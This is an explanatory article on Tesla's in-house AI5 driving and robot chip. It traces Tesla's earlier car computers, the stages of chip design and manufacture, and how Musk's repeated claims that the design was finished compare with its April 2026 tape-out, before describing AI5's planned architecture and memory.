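# Tesla's AI5 chip and Musk's January 2026 claim that its design was almost done

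## Tesla's car computers and how a chip gets made

On 17 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the design of AI5, the company's next in-house AI processor, was "almost done" and that its successor, AI6, was in early stages. He added that Tesla was aiming for a nine-month design cycle, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla ‘almost done’ with AI5 design* (2026).

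AI5 belongs to a line of computers that Tesla has put in its cars to run driver-assistance software, which it now sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD). The software uses pictures from the car's cameras to work out how to steer, brake and accelerate. Most of this work happens in neural networks, which repeatedly multiply inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the results. Tesla trains the networks in data centres by running large amounts of recorded driving through them and adjusting the weights until the output improves. The car's computer then runs the trained networks on new pictures with the weights fixed, which is called inference.

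### From Mobileye to AI4

Tesla at first bought its car computers from other companies. Hardware 1 went into cars in late 2014 with a chip from the Israeli company Mobileye. WikiChip's *Tesla FSD*, an entry in an online processor reference, lists the chip as an EyeQ3 that draws 2.5 watts. The two companies fell out in 2016, and from October of that year Tesla installed a computer from Nvidia, the American maker of graphics chips. This computer, Hardware 2, could perform about 10 to 12 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second (TOPS) and had 8 gigabytes of main memory, plus another 4 for its graphics chip. Hardware 2.5, a modest revision, followed in August 2017.

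By then Tesla was far into developing its own chip. It had formed a design team in February 2016, under Jim Keller and Pete Bannon, because it saw nothing suitable on the market. The result was AI3, also called Hardware 3, which reached customers in the Model S and Model X in March 2019 and in the Model 3 a month later. It had to fit the Nvidia computer's slot behind the glove compartment and use the same connectors and cooling, so that Tesla could retrofit older cars. The board carries two identical chips, each with its own memory and power supply. Each chip independently works out a plan for the car, and the car acts only when the plans agree.

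AI4, or Hardware 4, followed in early 2023, nearly four years after AI3. It still has two chips and keeps much of AI3's design. The AI3 figures below come from WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, which draws on Tesla's presentations. Most of the AI4 figures come from *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, by Patel and Kostovic (2023) at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| | AI3 | AI4 |
|---|---|---|
| First customer cars | March 2019 | early 2023 |
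| Manufacturer and process node | Samsung, 14 nm | Samsung, 7 nm |
| Neural-network accelerators per chip | 2 | 3 |
| Peak speed per chip | 73.7 TOPS | about 122 TOPS |
| Memory per chip | up to 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 68 GB/s | 224 GB/s |
| Power of the whole computer | 72 W in use | 160 W on the label |

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, in nanometres, once described the size of features on the chip and is now closer to a brand name, but a lower number still means smaller transistors, more of them per square millimetre, and less energy for each operation. AI3 holds six billion transistors on 260 square millimetres. Its 14-nanometre node was already mature when Tesla picked it. According to WikiChip, Tesla did so because of cost and the supply of ready-made circuit blocks. Yole Group, an outside firm that takes chips apart to analyse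 them, assumes AI4 uses Samsung's 7-nanometre process. Newer nodes also make chips harder to design. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes more design rules and higher design costs with each generation.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

TOPS measures peak arithmetic speed, and AI3's figure follows from its design. Each accelerator has a grid of 96 by 96 units, and each unit performs one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The whole grid therefore performs 18,432 operations per tick, or 36.9 trillion per second at two billion ticks per second. The chip has two accelerators, which brings the total to 73.7 TOPS. Patel and Kostovic count three accelerators of the same size in AI4, running 10% faster, which gives about 122 TOPS.

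The TOPS figure is a maximum, and companies can easily misuse it. When Tesla unveiled AI3 in April 2019, it compared its two-chip computer, at 144 TOPS, with a single Nvidia chip, Xavier, which it said delivered 21. Nvidia replied in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* that Xavier delivers 30 and that the fair comparison was with its larger Pegasus computer, at 320. Pegasus, however, draws 500 watts, about seven times as much as AI3. The two AI3 chips also do the same work as a check on each other, so the car never had 144 TOPS of separate driving computation.

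Estimates of AI4's speed differ. Electrek's *Tesla AI4 vs. NVIDIA Thor*, from November 2025, estimates 100 to 150 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for both chips together, roughly half of what Patel and Kostovic's count implies. Their figure is probably better because it follows from the number of units and the clock speed, and Electrek's range would fit a single chip. Speed also depends on the precision of the numbers being multiplied. According to the same article, Nvidia's newer car chip, Thor, reaches 1,000 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 TOPS with less precise 4-bit ones, so a quoted speed means little unless the precision is known.

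Memory is a separate limit. Its capacity limits how large a network the chip can hold, and its bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to and from memory each second, limits how fast the chip can read the weights. Tesla designed AI3 around convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it many times. To take advantage of this, each accelerator has 32 megabytes of fast memory beside its arithmetic units and reads 384 bytes from it on every tick. That is about 770 gigabytes per second, eleven times what the main memory can supply.

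The scheme works less well for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They tend to have many more weights, and when a transformer produces its output one piece at a time, the chip has to read the weights again for every piece. If the weights filled 4 gigabytes, AI3 would need about 59 milliseconds to read them once, which would limit it to 17 passes per second however many TOPS it has. AI4 would need 18 milliseconds and would be limited to 56 passes per second.

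In April 2026, Musk conceded that AI3 would never drive without supervision and blamed its memory bandwidth, which he told investors is only one-eighth of AI4's, according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Published figures point to a smaller gap. AI4 has 3.3 times AI3's bandwidth by Patel and Kostovic's numbers, and would have 5.6 times by Electrek's estimate of 384 gigabytes per second. An eightfold gap would require about 546 gigabytes per second. AI4 clearly does have more bandwidth, though, and Patel and Kostovic had noticed in 2023 that Tesla raised bandwidth by much more than arithmetic speed, which suggested to them that AI3 had trouble keeping its arithmetic units busy.

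The concession covers the millions of vehicles in which Tesla installed AI3 from early 2019 through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Owners who paid for FSD can take a discounted trade-in or have Tesla replace the computer and cameras.

A data-centre chip would have bandwidth to spare but would suit a car poorly, because a car's computer draws its power from the battery and has to shed its heat from a small box behind the dashboard. In slides for the 2019 Hot Chips processor conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues gave the limits for AI3 as 100 watts for the computer and 40 for each chip. Response time matters just as much. A data centre can process many requests in one batch, using each weight it fetches for all of them, but a car has only one set of pictures and needs an answer at once. At 100 kilometres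 per hour, it covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second. Tesla therefore optimised AI3 for a batch of one. Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, faces similar limits. Musk said on the April call that it must be able to keep doing useful work when it loses its connection, so it cannot leave all its computing to a distant data centre.

### From architecture to volume production

AI3 also has the best public timetable of any Tesla chip. Tesla presented the dates in April 2019, and the engineer James Hamilton wrote them down in *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one particular use.) The table combines his dates with WikiChip's account of the same project.

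| Date | Point reached | Months since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Design team forms | |
| August 2017 | Design done, files go to Samsung | 18 |
| December 2017 | First chips come back | 4 |
| April 2018 | Revised design goes to Samsung | 4 |
| July 2018 | Chip passes qualification | 3 |
| December 2018 | Full software runs, employees' cars get the computer | 5 |
| March 2019 | First customer cars | 3 |

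Work on any chip of this kind follows much the same order. AnySilicon's *ASIC Design Flow* starts with a specification and an architecture. The architects decide what the chip must do, how much power it may draw, and which blocks it will contain. Mistakes at this stage are among the most expensive, because they may not show until after manufacture. The target for AI3 was more than 50 TOPS. Tesla designed the neural-network accelerator itself and bought proven designs for most of the rest, including the general-purpose processors, the graphics unit and the memory controller. Bannon and colleagues say that choice helped simplify the work, as did simpler wiring for clock and power. They put the time from architecture to tape-out at 14 months. Hamilton's figure of 18 months starts earlier, when Bannon joined.

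Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language, which looks like program code but specifies circuits. The code defines what each storage element on the chip should hold after the next clock tick, given what the others hold now. Engineers also add blocks bought from other companies at this stage, so they don't have to write and check those from scratch.

Verification is the search for errors in that logic before anyone manufactures it. Engineers simulate the chip, feed it test cases, and for some parts prove mathematically that the logic can never misbehave in a given way. *How a chip is designed*, a primer on the forum LessWrong, says this can often take more effort than writing the logic. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the industry's main survey, found that verification takes up roughly half of project time. At that rate, it would have taken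 up about seven of AI3's 14 months, overlapping with the other design work.

The next step is physical layout. Software translates the logic into gates, the basic switches of a digital circuit. AI3 has 250 million of them. The layout team places every gate and routes the wires between them. The layout must follow the geometric rules of the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and meet the targets for area, timing and speed. When the layout passes all its checks, the team has a file describing the chip's geometry. Design & Reuse defines tape-out as the point when that file goes to the foundry.

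*ASIC Design Flow Diagram*, a lecture slide by Greaves at the University of Cambridge, suggests that getting from design capture to fabrication might take six months. The slide dates from 2018 or earlier and gives students a rough idea of the process, so it is a weak guide to a large processor. Tesla took more than twice that long on AI3, even though it used a mature node and a good deal of bought-in circuitry.

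After tape-out, the foundry makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. It projects these patterns onto a silicon wafer one after another, etching material away or adding more between exposures. AI3 has twelve layers of metal wiring above its transistors. The finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, which are then cut apart, tested and put into packages that connect them to a circuit board. AI3's package is 37.5 millimetres square and has 2,116 contacts. Making the masks, fabricating the chips and packaging them took four months in total, according to Hamilton's dates, which do not separate the three steps.

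The first samples go to the designers, who power them up, run real software on them, and look for faults that simulation missed. AI3's first chips worked fully, according to WikiChip, but Tesla still changed the design and sent a second version, B0, to Samsung four months after the samples arrived. A revision like this, called a respin, requires another tape-out, new masks for the layers that change, and another pass through the factory.

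A chip for cars must also pass qualification. The usual standard is AEC-Q100, a series of stress tests from the Automotive Electronics Council that trigger the known ways a chip can fail. AI3 passed in July 2018, so manufacturing and qualifying the B0 version took three months. That was quick, partly because the first version already worked. Volume production, meaning manufacture in the numbers a product line needs, began soon after. Tesla started putting the computer in customers' cars eight months later, after finishing the software and testing the computer in employees' cars.

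One successful project is weak evidence for a general rule, and outside guides to chip planning put more weight on what can go wrong. AnySilicon blames schedule failures on the habit of reducing a schedule to one date for tape-out and another for the first chips. It advises planning in phases, with room in each for repeated attempts and an explicit reserve of time.

### How often the first chips work

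It was not unusual for AI3 to need a second version. First-silicon success means that the first chips from the factory are good enough to go into production without a respin, and few projects now achieve it. In September 2026 Siemens EDA, a division of Siemens that sells chip-design software, published results from its survey with the Wilson Research Group. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Of the 604 people in the sample, 320 worked on custom chips, such as AI5, and 284 on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people.

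Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule. Harry Foster, who runs the study at Siemens EDA, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that 75% of projects were behind schedule in the 2024 round, up from about two-thirds in earlier years. He said the rate of first-silicon success had historically been around 30% and fell to 24% in the round before 2024.

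Siemens EDA changed how it recruits survey participants in 2024, so part of the fall from 24% to 14% may reflect a change in who answered. The later fall to 5% is easier to trust because the 2024 and 2026 rounds used the same method. The 2026 sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which makes it less representative of the industry but more relevant to AI5, a chip of that kind. Siemens EDA also sells verification tools, so alarming numbers about verification may help its business.

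In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially marked at companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including carmakers. Tesla fits this description only loosely, because by 2026 it had been designing chips for ten years.

A design's first chips can work even if it needs a respin. AI3's first chips worked, though it counts as a miss by this measure. Many faults appear only when the whole system runs. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a product may fail when its parts interact under real workloads, even if every block is correct and the software starts up in emulation. The company does not blame the falling success rate on any single cause.

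### What remains when a design is "done"

"Done" can refer to different points in this sequence. It may mean that the team has frozen the design and will add nothing more, though the last of the verification and much of the layout may remain. Electrek, in its report on Musk's post, estimates several months from a freeze to tape-out and first samples, then a long period of testing. "Done" may also mean that the layout file is ready for the foundry. The design work is then over, at least until the samples come back, but no masks or chips have been made yet.

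Tesla used the word in the later sense for AI3. Hamilton's notes put "design done" in August 2017, the same month that Tesla released the chip for manufacturing, according to WikiChip. Masks, fabrication, packaging, testing, the respin, qualification, the start of volume production and the last of the software took another 19 months, one month longer than the design. Tesla didn't announce AI5's tape-out until April 2026, so when Musk called the design almost done in January, the work that took 19 months for AI3 had not begun.

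## From "finished" to "almost done": the schedule from 2024 to January 2026

When Musk called the AI5 design "almost done" in January 2026, he and Tesla had been describing it as complete or close to complete for almost 21 months. They had also given several dates for its arrival in cars, and the earliest had passed.

### Complete for the first time, in 2024

On its first-quarter earnings call on 23 April 2024, Tesla said that Hardware 5, as it then called the chip, was "pretty much designed" and that it hoped to have the chip in cars towards the end of 2025. The remark comes from transcript passages that readers marked on Docoh, a site for annotating company documents, and the date of the call comes from Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

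Seven weeks later, at the annual shareholder meeting on 13 June, Musk dropped the hedges and said that Tesla had "just completed design on Hardware 5" and had renamed it AI5. He expected it to be ten times as capable as AI4 and to draw as much as 700 or 800 watts. It would be in Optimus and "in all cars in about 18 months", according to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript* (2024). Singh calculated in *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0* that this meant roughly December 2025. Klender (2024) reported in Teslarati that on 20 June Musk gave a slightly looser date on X, the second half of 2025.

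Eighteen months was a tight schedule even for a design that was ready to manufacture. AI3 had taken 19 months to get from tape-out to the first customer cars, and Musk was promising AI5 in every car Tesla made. So the date was credible only if Tesla was about to tape out AI5 in June 2024, which it did not do for another 22 months.

### Finished again, in July 2025

On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, Musk said he expected AI5 to enter volume production by the end of 2026. A contributor to SemiWiki (2025), a chip-industry forum, noted that this was a full year later than the previous target of the very end of 2025 or early 2026. Tesla gave no reason for the delay.

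Four days after the call, Musk wrote on X that AI5 "just finished design", a statement critics would hold against him in January. Samsung had just disclosed a chip-making contract worth about $16.5 billion, and Musk confirmed that Tesla was the customer. He wrote that Samsung's new Texas factory would make AI6, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would make AI5, at first in Taiwan and later in Arizona. The newswire Trade The News (2025) carried the post late on 27 July, US Eastern time.

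Musk mentioned AI5 in passing in a post about another chip, and he did not say what stage "finished" referred to. Many people took it to mean tape-out, as Electrek recalled in April 2026. That was a reasonable guess, because it fit what Musk had just told investors, which was to expect volume production by the end of 2026. Automotive-grade AI chips usually reach volume production 12 to 18 months after tape-out, according to the same article, so a tape-out at the end of July 2025 would have led to volume production between July 2026 and January 2027.

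### Tesla closes Dojo

Tesla was also designing chips for Dojo, its in-house supercomputer for training the FSD networks on video from its cars. These chips had a different architecture from the ones in the cars. On the July call, Musk still expected Dojo 2 to be running at scale during 2026, with the capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. But he was already wondering whether to combine Dojo 3 and AI6 into a single design. A car or robot would use two of these shared chips, and a server board would use more.

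Musk closed Dojo within weeks. Bloomberg News reported in August 2025 that Tesla had disbanded the project, and other reports said its leader was leaving. According to Global China EV's *Tesla "almost done" with AI5 chip design* (2026), Musk said that developing two fundamentally different AI chips in parallel wasted resources. Tesla would concentrate on AI5, AI6 and their successors, which he expected to be very good at inference and adequate for training.

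Musk wrote about AI5 again on 6 September, after what he called a "great design review" with the chip's team. He said that going from two chip architectures to one meant all of Tesla's chip engineers could work on the same product. Tesla continued to hold AI5 design reviews after that, although EVBase's *Tesla’s AI5 and AI6 Chips* (2025) took his statement to mean that Tesla had just completed the chip's design review.

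### Volume production moves to mid-2027

Electrek's *Elon Musk hypes Tesla 8th gen AI chip* (2025) quotes Musk's post from the start of November about another AI5 review, a long one with engineers from California and Texas. A few days later, he gave a new production schedule. Tesla would have samples "and maybe a small number of units in 2026", but could not reach high volume until 2027, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025). The market-research firm TrendForce read this as a hint of delay, since a Korean report had put AI5's mass production in 2026.

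On 15 November 2025, Musk wrote that he had just come out of "the AI5 Saturday chip design review", in a post that ArenaEV (2025) reproduces. He added that Tesla would not have enough AI5 chips to switch over its production lines until mid-2027, because it needed "several hundred thousand completed AI5 boards line side". Electrek's *Tesla delays next-gen AI5 chip to mid-2027* (2025) called this a slip of nearly two years and pointed out that the Cybercab, Tesla's planned robotaxi, would now have to launch with AI4.

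"Line side" means in stock next to the assembly line. Tesla builds cars continuously, and presumably it doesn't want to redesign a car around a new computer and then run out of computers. Having several hundred thousand finished boards takes much more than starting volume production, which is what Musk had promised for the end of 2026. Some of the apparent slip since July may therefore come from his giving a date for a different milestone. The new date was about six months later than the July target. Electrek counted its two years from the second half of 2025, the date Musk gave in June 2024.

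Between April 2024 and November 2025, AI5 did not come noticeably closer. In April 2024 it was about 20 months from reaching cars, by Tesla's own account, and in June 2024 it was 18 months away. In July 2025, volume production was 17 months away, and in November 2025, switching the car lines to AI5 was 19 months away. These milestones differ a little.

The mid-2027 date was at least realistic. Tesla taped out the chip in April 2026, and adding Electrek's 12 to 18 months gives a range of April to October 2027.

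The reviews also showed that engineers were still working on the design that Musk had called finished. The automotive-data firm MarkLines reported in *Tesla’s production of advanced AI5 chips for autonomy delayed until mid-2027* that the chip "still remains in the design stage". On Sunday 23 November, a week after the delay, Musk himself wrote, "We are close to taping out AI5", and said Tesla was starting work on AI6. Invezz's *Musk says Tesla nearing AI5 chip completion, begins work on AI6* reports that he used the same post to ask engineers to apply for jobs and to set a target of one new chip in volume production every 12 months.

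TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) adds that AI5 had passed its design review by then. This fits MarkLines's description, since layout and checking can still come after a review.

### The post of 17 January 2026

Eight weeks later, on a Saturday morning, Musk began another post with "Our AI5 chip design is almost done and AI6 is in early stages". Both Electrek and Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Is Almost Done* quote this wording. He said that AI7, AI8 and AI9 would follow and that Tesla was aiming for a nine-month design cycle. He also invited readers to join the company and work on what he predicted would be "the highest volume AI chips in the world by far".

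In the post, Musk described only AI5's design as almost done. He did not claim that a chip existed, that Tesla had sent anything to a foundry, or that samples were on their way. He gave no date for tape-out or production, and he neither repeated nor changed the mid-2027 date from November.

Musk's January 2026 statement was also a job advertisement meant to interest chip engineers in Tesla, and a long list of future chips does that better than a careful account of the current one. That is a reason to discount the roadmap and the prediction about volume. It's a weaker reason to discount the remark about AI5, because "almost done" was a weaker claim than he had made before. If he had only wanted to impress applicants, he could have repeated that AI5 was finished.

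Tesla was "close to taping out" in the November post, and the design was "almost done" in the January one. The two phrases describe much the same point in the work, so the January post shows little visible progress.

The next day Musk said that Tesla would restart work on Dojo3, the third version of its training computer, and tied the decision to AI5's progress, according to Global China EV. (The site dates both weekend posts a day late, probably because of the time difference.) He again appealed for engineers in this post.

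The revival reversed the August decision after about five months, but it does not flatly contradict Musk's reason for that decision. If Dojo and AI5 were competing for the same engineers, the problem would ease once AI5 needed fewer of them. The timing also suggests that AI5 had kept much of the team busy through the autumn, which would not have happened if the design had been complete in July.

### How people received it

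Sites that follow Tesla closely disagreed about the post. Tesla North presented it as a sign that the company's chip roadmap was "accelerating rapidly". Herbert Ong, a Tesla community commentator quoted by Global China EV, argued that shorter design cycles would let the engineers learn faster and that the advantage would compound. Both accepted the schedule without explaining why a design that was finished in July needed more work in January.

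Electrek put that discrepancy in its headline. Its article seems to conclude that either Musk had lied or the chip had failed at some step between design freeze and volume production, but it has no evidence for either. Electrek also doubted the nine-month target because Tesla's chip generations had been years apart.

Musk's January 2026 claim that the AI5 design was almost done does contradict his earlier statements that it was finished, and Electrek could have made more of this. Its article goes back only to July 2025, but Musk had told shareholders in June 2024 that the design was complete. He had therefore announced its completion twice, thirteen months apart, using the word "just" both times.

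Electrek also complained that Tesla had sold customers the promise of unsupervised driving on earlier computers and had not delivered it, so talk of AI7 and AI8 left "a bad taste" with owners of AI3 cars. The site had made the same argument in November, noting that Tesla had been selling the promise since its second-generation computer and had already retrofitted some cars with that computer to AI3. Musk's concession about AI3 in April 2026 confirmed the complaint.

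But the concession weakens the January article's further claim that nothing pointed to the car's computer as the bottleneck, because AI3 clearly was one. The claim holds up better for AI4, since Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reports that by April Musk no longer considered AI5 a "pressing issue" for Tesla's cars.

Musk's record with dates on other products is also relevant. Three days after the AI5 post, he warned that early production of the Cybercab and Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything in them was new. In reporting the warning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* that in 2017 Musk wanted Tesla to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by December, a rate it reached in the summer of 2018. The article does not discuss AI5, and a car factory is a poor guide to a chip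 project. Still, this record is a good reason to treat any date from Musk as the earliest possible one.

### What "finished" could have meant

All these statements can be checked against the tape-out, which Musk announced on 15 April 2026, according to TechNode's *Tesla completes AI5 chip tape-out to be manufactured by TSMC and Samsung* (2026).

| Date | Description of the AI5 design | Months until tape-out |
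|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | "pretty much designed" | 24 |
| 13 June 2024 | "just completed design" | 22 |
| 27 July 2025 | "just finished design" | 9 |
| 23 November 2025 | "close to taping out" | 5 |
| 17 January 2026 | "almost done" | 3 |

"Almost done" was a fair description of the design in January, since three months is a short time in a project of this size. November's "close" was a bit generous. Only the two claims that the design was finished need explaining.

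Musk may have misspoken or exaggerated in July 2025. If "finished" meant ready for the foundry, it was false. The autumn reviews show that, and so does Musk's statement to investors in April 2026 that the team had worked "every weekend for six months straight, including every holiday", to reach tape-out. Six months before tape-out was mid-October 2025, well after the design was supposedly finished. His public statements don't establish whether he knew in July how much work remained, so the evidence doesn't show that he lied.

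Alternatively, Tesla may have finished the design and then changed it. Two events after July could have caused this. Tesla closed Dojo and gave its car chips some of the training work, which might have changed what AI5 had to do. Tesla also added a manufacturer, since Musk named only TSMC for AI5 in July but had confirmed Samsung as well by the autumn, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant* reports.

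Adding Samsung meant more design work but not a new architecture, because each foundry needs its own layout of the same logic. Musk said in early November that the TSMC and Samsung versions would differ slightly because the two companies "translate designs to physical form differently".

Tesla is unlikely to have redesigned AI5 from scratch after Musk called it finished in July 2025. The chip taped out less than nine months later, while AI3 took 14 months to go from architecture to tape-out. Tesla could have revised parts of AI5 in that time, but Musk mentioned no redesign when he announced the delay.

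The remaining explanation is that "finished" and "almost done" referred to different milestones. In July the team may have completed the architecture and most of the logic, leaving the rest of the verification and the physical layout, which Musk called "almost done" in January. This explanation fits the sequence best because it accounts for the reviews, the November remark about tape-out and the months of weekend work. Nine months is also a believable time for laying out and checking a large chip on an advanced node, especially for two foundries.

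Musk may have meant one stage in July and a later one in January, but he used the word "design" both times, so nobody reading his posts could have known. The end-of-2026 production date made the confusion worse. Tape-out in April 2026 would have left about eight months to manufacture, test and qualify the chip, and AI3 needed eleven. So even if the July statement was true of some milestone, the schedule that went with it assumed a design further along than it was.

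Different milestones are a much weaker excuse for what Musk said in June 2024. If Tesla had completed only the architecture by then, a chip developed at AI3's pace would have reached customers' cars about 33 months later, in early 2027, but Musk promised it within 18 months. Either he badly overstated how far the work had come or Tesla later discarded much of that design and began again. Tesla had time for a restart, since 22 months is more than AI3 needed from architecture to tape-out, and a restart would also explain the year that AI5 had lost by July 2025. But Tesla has not said that it restarted the design, so overstatement is the simpler explanation.

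## What AI5 was designed to do

Musk gave his fullest accounts of AI5 in autumn 2025, on the 22 October earnings call (transcribed by AlphaStreet) and at the annual shareholder meeting in November (automatic captions at askmusk.pages.dev). These accounts are relevant to whether Tesla restarted the design after June 2024. At the meeting, he conceded that Tesla had "made some mistakes" with AI5 but said it was back on track.

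Musk didn't say what the mistakes were, but power use may have been one. In 2024 he expected AI5 to draw as much as 700 or 800 watts, and by November 2025 he was promoting a chip that needed a fraction of the power of Nvidia's data-centre chips. That change makes a partial restart seem more plausible than the dates alone suggested, though the mistakes could just as well have been in planning.

### What Tesla took out

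On the October call, Musk attributed AI5's expected gains to Tesla being its own customer. Tesla writes the software and builds the cars and robots that run it, so its engineers know what the chip has to do and what it doesn't need. He named two parts of AI4 that they had left out of AI5.

One of the parts Tesla removed is the conventional graphics processor (GPU) that AI3 and AI4 have beside their neural-network accelerators. Like an accelerator, a GPU does many simple calculations in parallel, but it also contains circuits for drawing images, and programmers can use it for tasks the accelerators can't handle. Musk said Tesla deleted it because AI5 "basically is a GPU". He presumably meant that the new accelerators are flexible enough to take over those tasks.

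The other is the image signal processor, which turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a picture that looks right to people by filling in missing colours, reducing noise and adjusting the brightness. A neural network can learn to work from the raw readings, so a chip that only feeds networks can skip this step. That is probably why Tesla removed it, though Musk gave no reason on the call. He mentioned a "long list" of other deletions without naming any.

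Removing a block saves its area and some of the wiring around it. A chip with ten blocks has 45 possible pairs to connect, while a chip with six has 15. Not every pair needs a link. Musk compared the links to highways and argued that designers have to make them wide when they don't know how much data will flow between two blocks. Nvidia has this problem because it sells to many customers with different needs, whereas Tesla can measure the traffic in its own software and build only what it needs.

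Musk said the resulting chip fits in half a reticle. A reticle here means the largest area a chip-making machine can print in one exposure, normally 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Half of that is about 430 square millimetres, compared with 260 for AI3. Musk said this leaves a good margin for the wiring that connects the memory to the accelerators (which Tesla calls Trip), the ARM general-purpose processor cores, and the blocks that link the chip to other devices.

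Small chips are also cheaper to make, by more than the difference in area. Suppose a wafer has, on average, one fatal flaw per ten square centimetres, scattered at random. A chip of 4.29 square centimetres then has a 65% chance (e^−0.429) of having no flaw, while a chip that fills the whole reticle has a 42% chance (e^−0.858). The wafer also holds about twice as many of the smaller chips, so it produces roughly three times as many good ones. The real advantage is probably smaller, because companies that make very large chips can switch off damaged parts and sell the rest.

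### Integer arithmetic and softmax

At the November meeting, Musk said the vast majority of Tesla's inference uses integers, although AI5 can also handle floating-point numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. To add two of them, a circuit has to line up the exponents, add the digits, and shift the result back into standard form. An integer circuit only has to add, so it takes up less silicon and uses less energy.

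Converting a network's weights to integers introduces rounding error. An 8-bit integer can take values from −128 to 127. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, dividing them by 0.5/127 spreads them over that range. A weight of 0.1 becomes 25.4, which rounds to 25 and stands for 0.098. But if the network also has a weight of 5, the same integers must cover a range ten times as wide. The weight of 0.1 then becomes 2.54, which rounds to 3 and stands for 0.118, 18% too high. Musk said that Tesla therefore has to train its networks for integer inference. One way is to apply the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that still work when rounded.

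He added that everyone else trains for floating point, which is an exaggeration. Nvidia's chips also have fast integer modes, and other companies use them. AI3 was already multiplying 8-bit integers in 2019, so integer arithmetic can help explain an advantage over a chip built for floating point, but it can't explain AI5's gain over Tesla's earlier chips.

A better explanation for that gain is softmax, an operation that transformers use constantly. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to decide how much each part of its input should count. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the weight of item i is

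e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This takes exponentials and division, which a chip consisting mostly of units for multiplying and adding has to build out of many simpler steps. AI4 needs 40 such steps, according to Dataconomy's *Tesla's new AI5 chip promises 40x the performance of its predecessor* (2025). AI5 has circuits for softmax and needs only a few. AI4's weakness is understandable, since it kept much of the design of AI3, which Tesla had designed around convolutional networks.

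Dataconomy also lists built-in support for mixed precision and sparse tensors. Mixed precision lets a network use short numbers, which take less computation, in most places and longer ones where rounding would do harm. Sparse tensors are blocks of numbers that contain many zeros, and a chip can save time by skipping the multiplications by zero. Musk didn't mention either feature or softmax in his long answer about AI5 on the October call, so these details are less well supported than the deletions.

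### Memory and power

Musk gave no memory figures in that answer or in his November presentation. Dataconomy reports that AI5 has nine times AI4's memory and five times its bandwidth. One AI4 chip has 16 gigabytes, so an AI5 chip would have 144, which matches the figure in Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 96 gigabytes. Tesla had by then cut the memory to 72 gigabytes, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026).

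The original plan was probably for 144 gigabytes of memory rather than 96. Tesla North's *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Will Be the Best Inference Chip Yet* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Musk called AI5 "the best inference chip of any kind" for models below about 250 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, 250 billion parameters take up 125 gigabytes, which would fit in 144 but not in 96. At 8 bits each, they would need two 144-gigabyte chips.

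The type of memory was unclear for months. When Musk showed a sample in April 2026, Tom's Hardware counted twelve memory packages from the Korean manufacturer SK hynix and guessed that they were GDDR6 or GDDR7, the fast memory used in graphics cards (*Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*). AI4 uses GDDR6, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026). Twelve GDDR6 or GDDR7 packages would have 384 data connections and a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second, depending on the generation.

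But the guess of GDDR doesn't fit the capacity. A GDDR package normally holds 2 or 3 gigabytes, so twelve would hold at most 36. HardverFokusz.hu names LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones, whose packages hold much more. Twelve could hold 72 gigabytes at 6 gigabytes each, or 144 at 12 each. LPDDR5 is therefore more likely, which removes the basis for Tom's Hardware's bandwidth range.

The fivefold increase is therefore the best remaining guide to AI5's bandwidth. Patel and Kostovic put one AI4 chip at 224 gigabytes per second, so five times that is 1,120. If the comparison was with both chips on the AI4 board, AI5 would have 2,240 gigabytes per second, which would be high for twelve packages of phone memory.

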